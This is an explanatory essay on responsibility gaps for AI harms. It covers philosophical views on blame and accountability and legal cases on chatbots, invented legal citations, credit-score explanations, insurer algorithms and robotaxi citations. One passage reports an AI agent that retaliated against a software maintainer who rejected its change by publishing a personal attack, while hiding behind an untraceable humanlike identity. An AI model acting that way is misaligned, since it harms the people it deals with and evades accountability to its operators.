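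The fourth step leaves room for makers to be culpable. Danaher argues that the link between a maker and a particular harm weakens as robots act more independently, and that each maker's share of the blame may be very small because large teams build these robots. If a few engineers each deserve only a little blame for a death, there is still no one who deserves full blame for it.

A retributivist, who thinks wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, might deny that there is a gap, since if nobody did wrong, nobody is escaping a deserved punishment. Danaher accepts this, but replies that the frustrated wish to punish can still do harm, especially if people turn on a scapegoat. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions the wish itself and argues against relying on the intuitions behind it. The daughter's anger is easy to understand, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves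 it.

People might also satisfy the wish by blaming the robot. Danaher recalls the hotel owner in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. In one study he cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Danaher warns that manufacturers could shift blame onto their robots by making them more human-looking and less transparent.

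He also considers holding senior managers responsible for their robots, as military commanders are for their troops. If the rule were clear in advance, managers would have a reason to install off switches and delay risky products. But it would be hard to justify punishing the head of a careful company as if she had done the harm herself, since a retributivist thinks people should get no more punishment than they deserve.

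### Excusing people and exempting machines

Tollon (2022) argues in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* that anger at a person and anger at a robot can be mistaken in different ways. He starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that responsibility rests on feelings such as resentment and gratitude, which we have in response to the good or ill will others show us. Suppose a man on a plane spills his drink on the woman beside him. She has no reason to resent him if turbulence caused the spill, but she does if he smirked at her and poured it on purpose.

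Turbulence gives the man an excuse. He showed no ill will this time, but he is still the kind of agent who can deserve blame. A toddler who poured out the drink would be exempt, because toddlers are not yet that kind of agent. Her parents might still scold her, but only to teach her. Strawson called this way of treating someone the objective attitude.

Tollon thinks it is the right attitude to take towards AI systems. He argues that current systems are not responsible in any of the senses Shoemaker distinguished, since they care about nothing, make no judgments they could justify and cannot weigh other people's interests. Some of this is disputed for language models, as the arguments about norm sensitivity showed. A robot that only plans routes is an easier case. The daughter may feel like kicking it, but resenting it would make no more sense than resenting a phone that crashed.

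Exempting the robot does not exempt anyone else. The developer, the manager and the care assistant have at most an excuse, which a person offers when asked to justify herself. The daughter can ask the manager why the home let a robot choose its own routes near frail people, and she can reject a bad answer. All three remain answerable even if blaming them turns out to be inappropriate.

Tollon does not refute Matthias, because he does not try to show that some human is always blameworthy. He concludes that AI systems threaten the wider practice of holding people responsible but do not undermine it. Both could be right about the care home, where the practice may be working as it should even if nobody deserves blame.

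### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Tollon borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but he can't just point out that he was driving carefully and leave. We would expect him to feel worse about it than a bystander does, and perhaps to apologise to the parents and try to console them.

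This suggests that people can have something to answer for without having done wrong. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will*, asks whether people could close a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. He thinks they can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system caused, much as they can give permission simply by consenting. The manager might tell the daughter that the home put the robot in the corridor and that she will answer for what it did. The daughter could then expect an explanation and an apology from the manager herself. The manager would not be admitting to a fault, and it would be wrong to punish her for one.

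The philosopher Trystan Goetze also thinks that responsibility can go beyond fault, but he puts more weight on what people ought to do. He thinks that those who build AI systems are connected closely enough to what the systems do that they should take responsibility for it. This makes it easier to criticise a developer that refuses. If Goetze is right, a company that said nothing on its lawyers' advice would have failed in a duty rather than just declined an opportunity, though the daughter might have no way to enforce that duty.

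Anyone can offer to take responsibility, so an offer counts only if it comes from someone with a suitable connection to the harm. A visitor to the care home could not become answerable for the accident just by saying he took responsibility. It would not help much either if a junior press officer accepted responsibility on the developer's behalf, since she could not explain or change the robot's route.

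In a later paper, *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Kiener argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. This partly fits the care home, because the developer, the home and the manager could each be asked for a different part of the explanation. But if the developer and the home refer the daughter to each other, she is no better off than if nobody were responsible.

### Is there any point in blaming the robot?

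Whether a robot deserves blame and whether it is worth blaming are separate questions. In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges focus on the second. They ask how much of blame's usefulness to us would remain if we blamed systems that have at least something like beliefs and goals.

Altehenger and Menges identify six things that might make blame valuable. Blame can make the guilty suffer, but they doubt that this is valuable, and current systems probably can't suffer from it. It can change future behaviour if the system learns from being blamed or engineers act on the complaints. It can also start a conversation about what went wrong, protest against a victim's treatment, signal which norms the speaker cares about, and adjust a relationship, as when an employer stops trusting a careless butler with the staff plan.

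The last four can work even if the target understands nothing. People still discuss what American slaveholders did, though no slaveholder can reply, and they protest against dictators who will never hear of the protests. If a robot waiter served white customers first, the other diners might want to show their support for the victims. Blaming an innocent person is usually unfair because it hurts her, but this objection doesn't apply if blame can't hurt the robot. Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have a "pro tanto" reason to blame AI systems, a real reason that other considerations may outweigh.

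One worry is that blaming the robot may let its designer or owner escape blame. Those who defend blaming it accept this worry, but reply that sometimes no human is at fault, and sometimes the person at fault is out of reach when the victim needs support.

Their examples seem to support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. We still condemn the slaveholders, though they are dead, partly because they were people who could have answered for what they did. And apart from any effect on the robot, most of the benefits come from talking about what it did. The daughter can protest to the manager and the developer that residents' safety should come before quick deliveries, and they can change the robot's priorities. It is hard to see what she would gain by protesting to the robot as well.

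Teaching the robot through blame could even make things worse, as it would for a car that learned from impatient drivers' horns. A care robot that learned from complaints might start to use the corridors where residents complain least, which could be the ones where residents have the most severe dementia.

### Could a robot be responsible as a company is?

Altehenger and Menges build on the philosopher Christian List, who in a 2021 article compared AI systems with group agents such as companies. A company has goals and a view of its situation, acts on them, and can be responsible for what it does. List thinks an AI system could in principle be responsible in the same way. He suggests that it might need assets, financial guarantees or insurance, so that the system or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation. He thinks regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes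 settings only if the systems are built to act as moral agents, or if liability is transferred to someone else.

The comparison is persuasive about money but less so about answering for harm. If the care robot came with an insurance policy, the resident could receive compensation without having to prove that anyone was careless. A company can answer for harm because it includes people who understand a complaint, can explain what happened and may lose their jobs if they ignore it. Altehenger and Menges argue that this difference doesn't matter when we only want to withdraw our trust, since we can stop trusting a machine as easily as a firm. But the daughter also wants someone to explain the accident to her, and the insurance policy can't do that.

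If people were dissatisfied when only the banks paid for the financial crisis, they are unlikely to be satisfied when only a robot's insurer pays.

### Duties that do not depend on blame

An institution can give someone a duty without first deciding who is blameworthy. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes everyday praise and blame from accountability frameworks, the organised systems of rules that a group or institution uses to encourage some conduct and sanction other conduct. It argues that these frameworks can bring moral benefits that ordinary blame cannot, so organisations often have good moral reasons to set them up.

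The care home could adopt one. It might require the manager to take the robot out of service after any injury involving it, preserve its logs, report to the regulator within a day and explain the findings to the family. The manager would have these duties even if she had done nothing wrong, and she could lose her job for neglecting them. The daughter would know from the start whom to ask. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, with an actor, a forum and possible consequences, and it works whether or not anyone is at fault.

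But rules can also make the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and often the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude had to take over. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on their mistakes.

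In the care home, the care assistant is the most likely crumple zone. Suppose the home's policy required whoever sends the robot to make sure its route is safe. This would look like a sensible safeguard, but after the accident she would have broken it, even though she could neither see the route nor change it. Before blaming her, we should ask whether she could have prevented the accident with the information, authority and time her job gave her. Unlike the assistant, the manager who volunteers to answer for the robot can at least stop using it.

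Requiring a human to check everything can create the same problem. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist, and notes that nobody can require an expert to confirm each diagnosis, because the program is meant for places without one. A clinic could still make a nurse sign off on each result, but then there would be someone to blame and the diagnoses would be no safer.

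### When nobody can be found

There may also be no one to hold to account because of how people organise the development and use of a system. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved "regardless of effort". They analysed 15 academic papers and then 27 interviews from a broader project of their own, with 13 people from a technical background, seven from a legal one and seven who worked on the social side of AI. They had found the interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts. One researcher coded all the interviews, and the team settled disagreements by discussion.

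They sorted 315 passages from the papers and 248 from the interviews into 20 themes under nine headings. These are the totals for each heading:

| Condition | What it covers | Papers | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | So many people and firms share responsibility that none clearly has it | 69 | 55 |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a decision | 68 | 26 |
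| Accountability displacement | People pass the blame on, or defer to the system | 41 | 33 |
| Moral incapacity | The system cannot understand blame or learn from punishment | 29 | 12 |
| Ideological rationalisation | Firms present AI as inevitable or beyond control | 27 | 4 |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Speed and profit come first | 23 | 20 |
| Temporal rationalisation | Systems act or change too fast for oversight | 21 | 19 |
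| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or imprison the actor | 19 | 21 |
| Regulatory gap | Rules are unclear, or practitioners don't know them | 18 | 58 |

The numbers measure how much material supports each heading, not how common the condition is. The interviewees talked most about rules, and 20 of their passages concerned practitioners who did not know or use the standards that applied to them, but none of the 15 papers raised this problem. If the problem is widespread, writing more standards will do little good until someone makes sure that engineers have read them.

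The conditions also reinforce one another. For example, when several firms supply parts of a system, failures are harder to trace, and each firm can more easily blame another. One interviewee compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier.

"Regardless of effort" is stronger than the findings support. It holds only under the present arrangement, and Nguyen and colleagues say that most of the conditions could change. A firm can name one person who answers for a system, and lawmakers can make carelessness more expensive than care, though the firms that profit from the present arrangement may resist. The only conditions that no reform could remove come from the system's own incapacities, such as its inability to experience punishment. These rule out holding the system itself to account, but not a person or a firm, so they give us a reason to look for one.

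To illustrate their 20 themes, the researchers turned them into questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a humanlike identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

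The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The count is high partly because they chose an unusually autonomous system, as they acknowledge, and partly because some of the questions would get the same answer for any AI system now in use, such as whether it is a legal person and whether it can understand or experience consequences.

The attack was probably not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because someone had set up the agent and left it running, and that person may well have been careless. The maintainer couldn't find out who it was. The agent's human disguise made this worse, much as Danaher feared, although the disguise came from the program's default settings and not from a plan to avoid blame. A rule requiring operators to register their agents would have helped the maintainer, but it wouldn't help the resident, because she already knows whose robot she fell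 over.

### Which gaps are about blame?

Investigators should not assume at the start that nobody was to blame for what happened at the care home. They might find that the manager had stopped reading the logs, or that the developer had ignored reports of falls in other homes. If so, someone was at fault and there was no gap, though the fault had been hard to see. Only an investigation could show that all three parties took reasonable care, so somebody must have a duty to investigate, even if nobody turns out to be to blame.

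If everyone did take care, there is nobody to blame, and the same would be true if the careful porter had caused the harm with his trolley. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) asks what would be so bad about a future in which nobody could be blamed for the harm that AI causes. For the resident, the answer depends mostly on what else she gets. She needs someone to pay for her treatment, her daughter needs a truthful explanation, and the other residents need the robot to stop using the passage. None of these requires someone to blame, and blaming a person who was not at fault could make them harder to achieve, because a care assistant who expects to be blamed has a reason to keep quiet about what she saw.

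Danaher's retribution gap is also about blame, but its danger is the pressure to find a scapegoat. Lawmakers may be able to reduce that pressure by making sure that someone investigates and explains what happened, but they can't remove it by letting people punish someone who doesn't deserve it.

Insurance or liability without fault can close the compensation gap by ensuring that victims are paid, but payment does not by itself prevent the next accident. A home has less reason to worry about the robot's routes if its insurer pays every claim and never raises the premium. The people who can change the robot therefore need their own reason to do so, such as the prospect of a higher premium or of a regulator ordering them to stop using it.

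In 2004 Matthias argued that nobody controlled learning machines well enough to be responsible for everything they do. In 2023 he put the emphasis on power, telling The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". A company may not be able to predict what its system will do in a particular case, but it still decides whether to sell the system, what to test and when to withdraw it.

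## Who answers for what a deployed system says and decides?

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer for something the customer was told by a chatbot the airline had put on its website. The sum was small and the tribunal applied ordinary law. The case became well known because the airline denied that it was liable for what its own chatbot had said.

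### A refund after a funeral

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the reply from a screenshot, which told customers who had already travelled that they could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline ruled out requests made after travel.

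Moffatt bought separate tickets there and back, applied for the refund six days after the death, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the duty arose from the relationship between a business and its customer, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that customers could reach the correct information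 with one click, but it didn't explain why they should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another.

Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The phrase is his description of where the argument led, though people often attribute it to the airline. He answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

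The airline's argument, that a company is not liable for what its representatives say, would also have left a customer misled by a ticket clerk without a claim. So Rivers could reject it without deciding anything about AI, and he largely did. Nobody told him what kind of chatbot it was, and it may have picked its replies from a list that someone at the airline had written. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools, but nothing in the evidence shows that this chatbot was not pre-programmed.

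Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Later courts don't have to follow his decision. The legal scholar Steve Hedley told fellow academics that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, and that he expected many similar cases (Hedley (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Its main weakness for anyone relying on it is that Moffatt won because the airline had been careless. An airline might have won if it could prove that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, which would have left the customer in the same position as the resident with the broken hip.

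### Taking away a defence

A Utah statute rules out one version of Air Canada's argument. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that breaks a consumer protection law cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with it. The legislature first passed such a rule in 2024, replaced it in May 2025 through *S.B. 226* (2025), and amended the section in 2026. California has a similar rule against blaming a system's autonomy.

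The rule applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would not govern a negligence claim like Moffatt's. It also covers only systems that simulate conversation and produce unscripted output with little or no human oversight. Excluding scripted output makes sense, since a company is unlikely to disown a script that its own staff wrote.

Utah's rule removes a defence without creating an offence. The state still has to show that the business broke some other law and, if that law forbids only knowing deception, that somebody knew. The judges in *Quoine* faced the same difficulty when they had to decide whose knowledge counted. If a Utah firm's chatbot invents a discount, the firm can't blame the AI, but it may still be able to argue that nobody at the firm knew.

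### Why a chatbot cannot be an author

Rivers did not ask whether anyone at Air Canada had read the chatbot's reply before Moffatt did. Scientific journals, by contrast, require a person to read the text and vouch for it.

*Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires every author to meet four conditions. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the text or reviewed it critically, and approved the final version. The author must also agree to be accountable for the whole work, by making sure that questions about its accuracy or integrity are "appropriately investigated and resolved". A language model can already do much of what the first two conditions describe, but ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says it cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy,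 integrity and originality. The human authors are responsible for whatever the model produced. They must disclose that they used it, and hiding this may count as misconduct. The committee added these rules to a new section on AI in January 2026.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same view in its position statement (COPE, 2023). It added that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright licence. This legal reason is weaker than the first, because a legislature could remove it by giving AI systems some legal status. COPE has since revised its retraction guidelines, and Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that undisclosed use of AI is now among the grounds for retracting a paper.

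The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) accepts that AI systems can't answer for a paper but points out that many human authors can't either. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* describes medical trials spread over many sites, where a statistician may barely understand the hypothesis and nobody, not even the lead author, can vouch for every part. Levy thinks journals have to choose among three options. They could stop requiring accountability, in which case some AI systems may already deserve authorship. They could enforce the requirement strictly and stop counting many people as authors. Or they could ask each author to answer only for her own contribution, which would still exclude AI and would change current practice the least.

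Levy considers a milder reading of the ICMJE's condition, on which an author must make sure that someone looks into any problem but need not be able to defend every part of the paper. He rejects this reading as too easy to satisfy, since a research coordinator who took no part in the science could meet it. But an author has to meet all four of the ICMJE's conditions, and such a coordinator would fail the others. The milder reading seems better, because a reader who suspects that the data are wrong needs someone who is obliged to find out and will suffer if he doesn't. An author can do this without knowing everything about the paper, so a statistician can take on the obligation, but a chatbot can't.

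Accountability is harder to assign when an AI system carries out a whole research project. If the system does nearly all the work and a scientist only reads and approves the draft, neither qualifies as an author. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that scientists should do more of the work, preferably from the start, or at least audit the data or repeat an experiment before publication. That would give readers a person to question, but it helps only if the scientist actually does the checking. Courts have seen how readily people sign machine-written text without checking it.

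### What a lawyer's signature means

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline because a serving cart had struck his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document that cited them. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

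The airline's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they couldn't find most of the decisions. The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got more time by falsely telling the court he was on holiday, then filed a sworn statement with excerpts from the invented cases attached. Schwartz had again written the statement, and LoDuca had again not checked it.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. But the federal courts' Rule 11 makes lawyers responsible for the papers they sign, which Castel called a "gatekeeping role". LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the filing, still had to check it, even though he had neither written it nor used ChatGPT and trusted the colleague of more than 25 years who had.

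Judge Castel punished the lawyers because he found that they had deliberately avoided learning the truth and had misled the court. He wrote that things would look quite different if they had admitted the problem early. They and their firm had to pay $5,000. LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports that they also had to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

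The practice continued after the warning. By June 2026 the French lawyer Damien Charlotin had collected 1,600 examples of AI errors in court documents from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A clerk told one Louisiana lawyer that his draft contained invented quotations. He asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

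Penalties have become much heavier. In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes how the error got through. The partner knew that other partners would review her draft, while the lead lawyer did not think his final review included checking cases. Several people had read the document, and each could assume someone else had checked it.

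A client can also be penalized for a lawyer's filings. In February 2026 a New York judge found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had used AI to review the brief three times but had never checked the citations himself. Because he kept filing invented cases after a warning, the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's costs, as National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts.

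Courts have also begun to stop lawyers from practising. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months, and the Board of Immigration Appeals did the same in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026). On 13 November the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. She had called her mistakes "citation errors", but Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) reports that some of the genuine cases she cited contradicted her arguments. According to UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants*, the court thought a quick look at its public database would have exposed many of the errors.

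Eleven days later the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended Arleesha Wilson indefinitely. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) lists neglected clients and false statements to courts as well as four invented cases, so the citations were not the only reason for the suspension. An official of the state bar association told WVXU (*Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases*, 2026) that existing rules already covered most of this, since citing a fake case is a violation whoever invented it.

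Taking responsibility still seems to help. In November 2026 a judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway (Keckley, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, 2026). A New York lawyer who would not explain where her invented citations came from was fined $2,500. She told the court that she checks every citation by hand, but the judge found this could not be true because checking would have exposed the invented ones (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, 2026).

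The rule works well here because anyone can look up a court decision in a few minutes, so a lawyer who signs without looking has no good excuse. It would be harder to blame someone for signing a text she had no means of checking, such as a letter explaining why a program gave an applicant a low credit score.

### Asking for the reasons behind a score

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had indicated that the customer was not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitles people affected by certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the dispute over what that meant reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

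The court ruled in February 2025 that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two interests. A country may not replace this case-by-case weighing with a law that always exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

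The purpose of explaining a decision is to let the person contest it. A customer who learns that two recent changes of address lowered her score can reply that one of them is an error in the records, which she could not do if she were given only a formula.

The agency had to give the explanation, although the phone company had refused the contract. The ruling built on a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Without that rule, the lender could say that it didn't know how the score was produced, and the agency could say that it hadn't refused anyone.

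Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer that took a decision about them. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It could help most when a human took the final decision, because the data protection rule covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

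It is less clear when people can use the right in Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Someone refused a loan today could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from those duties. The lender could reply that the right depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and that those rules are not yet in force. People would be unwise to count on the right before December 2027.

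### Did a doctor decide?

In the United States, the central question in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is who decided to stop paying for patients' care. The families of two dead patients sued the health insurer in Minnesota in November 2023. Both patients had private plans under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The families allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, in place of a doctor's judgement, to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. They allege that it stopped paying when that time ran out, against the advice of the doctors treating them.

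The plaintiffs also allege that the program has an error rate of about 90 per cent, because patients who appeal against a refusal usually win. Even if the figure about appeals is right, it isn't the program's error rate. Only a tiny share of patients appeal, according to the complaint itself, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide that helps staff and families plan care.

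In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The insurer had told customers in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a court can determine whether it kept that promise without ruling on Medicare. At this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling contains no finding that the program decided anything or that any refusal was wrong. The surviving claims moved on to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other.

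If the families are right, a doctor's name on a refusal would not show that a doctor had made the decision. That evidence would have to come from how the staff worked, such as how long they spent on each case and how often they departed from the estimate.

### Deployer, signer or decision-maker?

Suppose a housing association uses a program to score applicants for flats. A manager decided to refuse everyone who scores below 40. A language model drafts the refusal letters and a caseworker signs them. One letter tells an applicant that her income is too low, but it is well above the minimum. The law could make the association answer for this because it deployed the system, the caseworker because she signed the letter, or the manager because he set the cutoff.

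Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, offers a way to compare them. He defines accountability much as Bovens does, but adds a step most definitions leave out, in which someone changes the AI system so that the harm doesn't recur.

The association is the easiest of the three to find, has money, and can change the program or stop using it. An applicant can claim against it without knowing who inside it did what, just as Moffatt never had to find out who had set up the chatbot. But an organisation that answers for everything its system says may come to treat complaints as a running cost. Air Canada could have paid $812.02 many times before an accurate chatbot became cheaper. And if the association had bought its scores from an outside agency, it might be unable to explain them, which is why the Court of Justice put the duty to explain scores on the agency that produces them.

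Making the caseworker answer for the letter ensures that someone reads it before it goes out. She would have caught the mistake in the stated income by comparing it with the applicant's file, but she could not have checked the score. If she signs 200 letters a day, her signature is little evidence that she checked any of them, and punishing her would make her the moral crumple zone that Elish described. The Illinois judge fined the firm five times as much as the partner who had used ChatGPT. Putting most of the penalty on the organisation seems right when it has arranged its work so that nobody checks.

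The best reason for making the manager answer is that the applicant mostly wants the flat, and only someone with power over the decision can give it to her. He can also defend the threshold of 40 or admit that it was arbitrary. But it is hard to establish who decided. An association can avoid duties that apply only to fully automated decisions by having a person click "approve", and it can avoid duties that apply only to human decisions by saying that the program decided. Article 86 avoids part of this problem because it covers any decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, however much or little a human added.

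These duties are compatible, and it would be a mistake to choose only one. The deployer should owe compensation and an explanation by default, because an outsider can always identify the deployer. It should also have to name someone who can reverse the system's decision. A signature is worth requiring only where the signer has the time and means to check what she signs.

### Could a model write the reasons?

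The association might use a language model both to announce its refusals and to explain them. Whether those explanations could satisfy a duty to give reasons depends on where the reasons come from.

If the manager himself refused an application because the flat was too small for the family, a model can draft the letter that explains his reason in clear English. Judges have long let their clerks draft opinions, and an opinion counts as the judge's because she reads it, agrees with it and adopts it. The manager can do the same with the letter.

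If the score decided the matter, the model has to be given accurate information about what affected the result. The association could get this by changing one item in the application at a time, running the program again and recording which changes alter the result. A letter saying that the applicant would have passed with one fewer change of address would then be close to what the Court of Justice suggested, and it wouldn't matter that a model had chosen the words. Without such a test, the model would probably produce a reason that looked plausible from the file, such as low income, whether or not it had affected the score. The applicant's letter could have gone wrong in this way.

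The hardest case is a model that both makes the decision and explains it. The Court of Justice asked for the principles that the agency actually applied, and the model's explanation may not give these, since such explanations often omit factors that influenced the decision. The explanation is therefore not enough on its own, though the association could test it by rerunning the application. A caseworker's signature would add nothing unless she knew the results of that test.

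Even if the explanation is accurate, the applicant still needs someone she can reply to. *Authorship and ChatGPT* argues that a text produced by ChatGPT has no author whom a reader could ask to justify it. The association can take on that role by adopting the letter as its own and dealing with her objections. If it sends the letter unread and passes her reply to the same model, which cannot change the outcome, nobody has answered her objections, even though she has received an explanation.

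Rivers's decision in *Moffatt* shows how much people can do with reasons they can check. Moffatt had paid $794.98 and $845.38 for the flights and correctly gave the total as $1,640.36, but Rivers "corrected" it to $1,630.36. He also made a mistake in adding up the parts of the reduced outward fare, which came out $10 too high. The award was therefore $20 too small. Anyone can find both errors because he set out every step of the calculation under his own name. Nobody could have found them if he had given only the total and a fluent paragraph about fairness.

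## Who answers for what a deployed system does on the road and online?

Early on 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it and found that it was a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet. AP's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* reports that the officers wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". They told Waymo about the "glitch" and said they hoped for some reprogramming. Sweeney (2025), in *Cops see illegal U-turn 'right in front of them'*, quotes Waymo's reply that it was looking into the situation and that its system is designed to follow the rules of the road.

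Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that a citation for bad driving had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence. The police therefore had nobody to cite when a Waymo car made an illegal turn. They could still penalise the company for illegal parking, because parking tickets go to the vehicle's owner. Waymo's cars in San Francisco collected more than 600 parking tickets and other citations in 2024, worth over $65,000, according to Dnistran's *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem*.

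### A notice without a fine

California had already passed a law about this. The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024) announced exactly a year before the San Bruno stop that the governor had signed his bill, AB 1777. But the DMV first had to write regulations for the part about traffic violations, and police could not use that part until 1 July 2026.

If the same car made the same turn now, the officer could issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" giving the alleged violation, the number plate, and the date, time and place. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), she may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and she leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if she has marked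 it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what, if anything, the manufacturer must correct.

The law uses "manufacturer" to mean whoever equipped the car to drive itself. When Waymo fits its technology to a finished Jaguar, Waymo receives the notice rather than Jaguar. This is sensible because only Waymo can change how the car drives.

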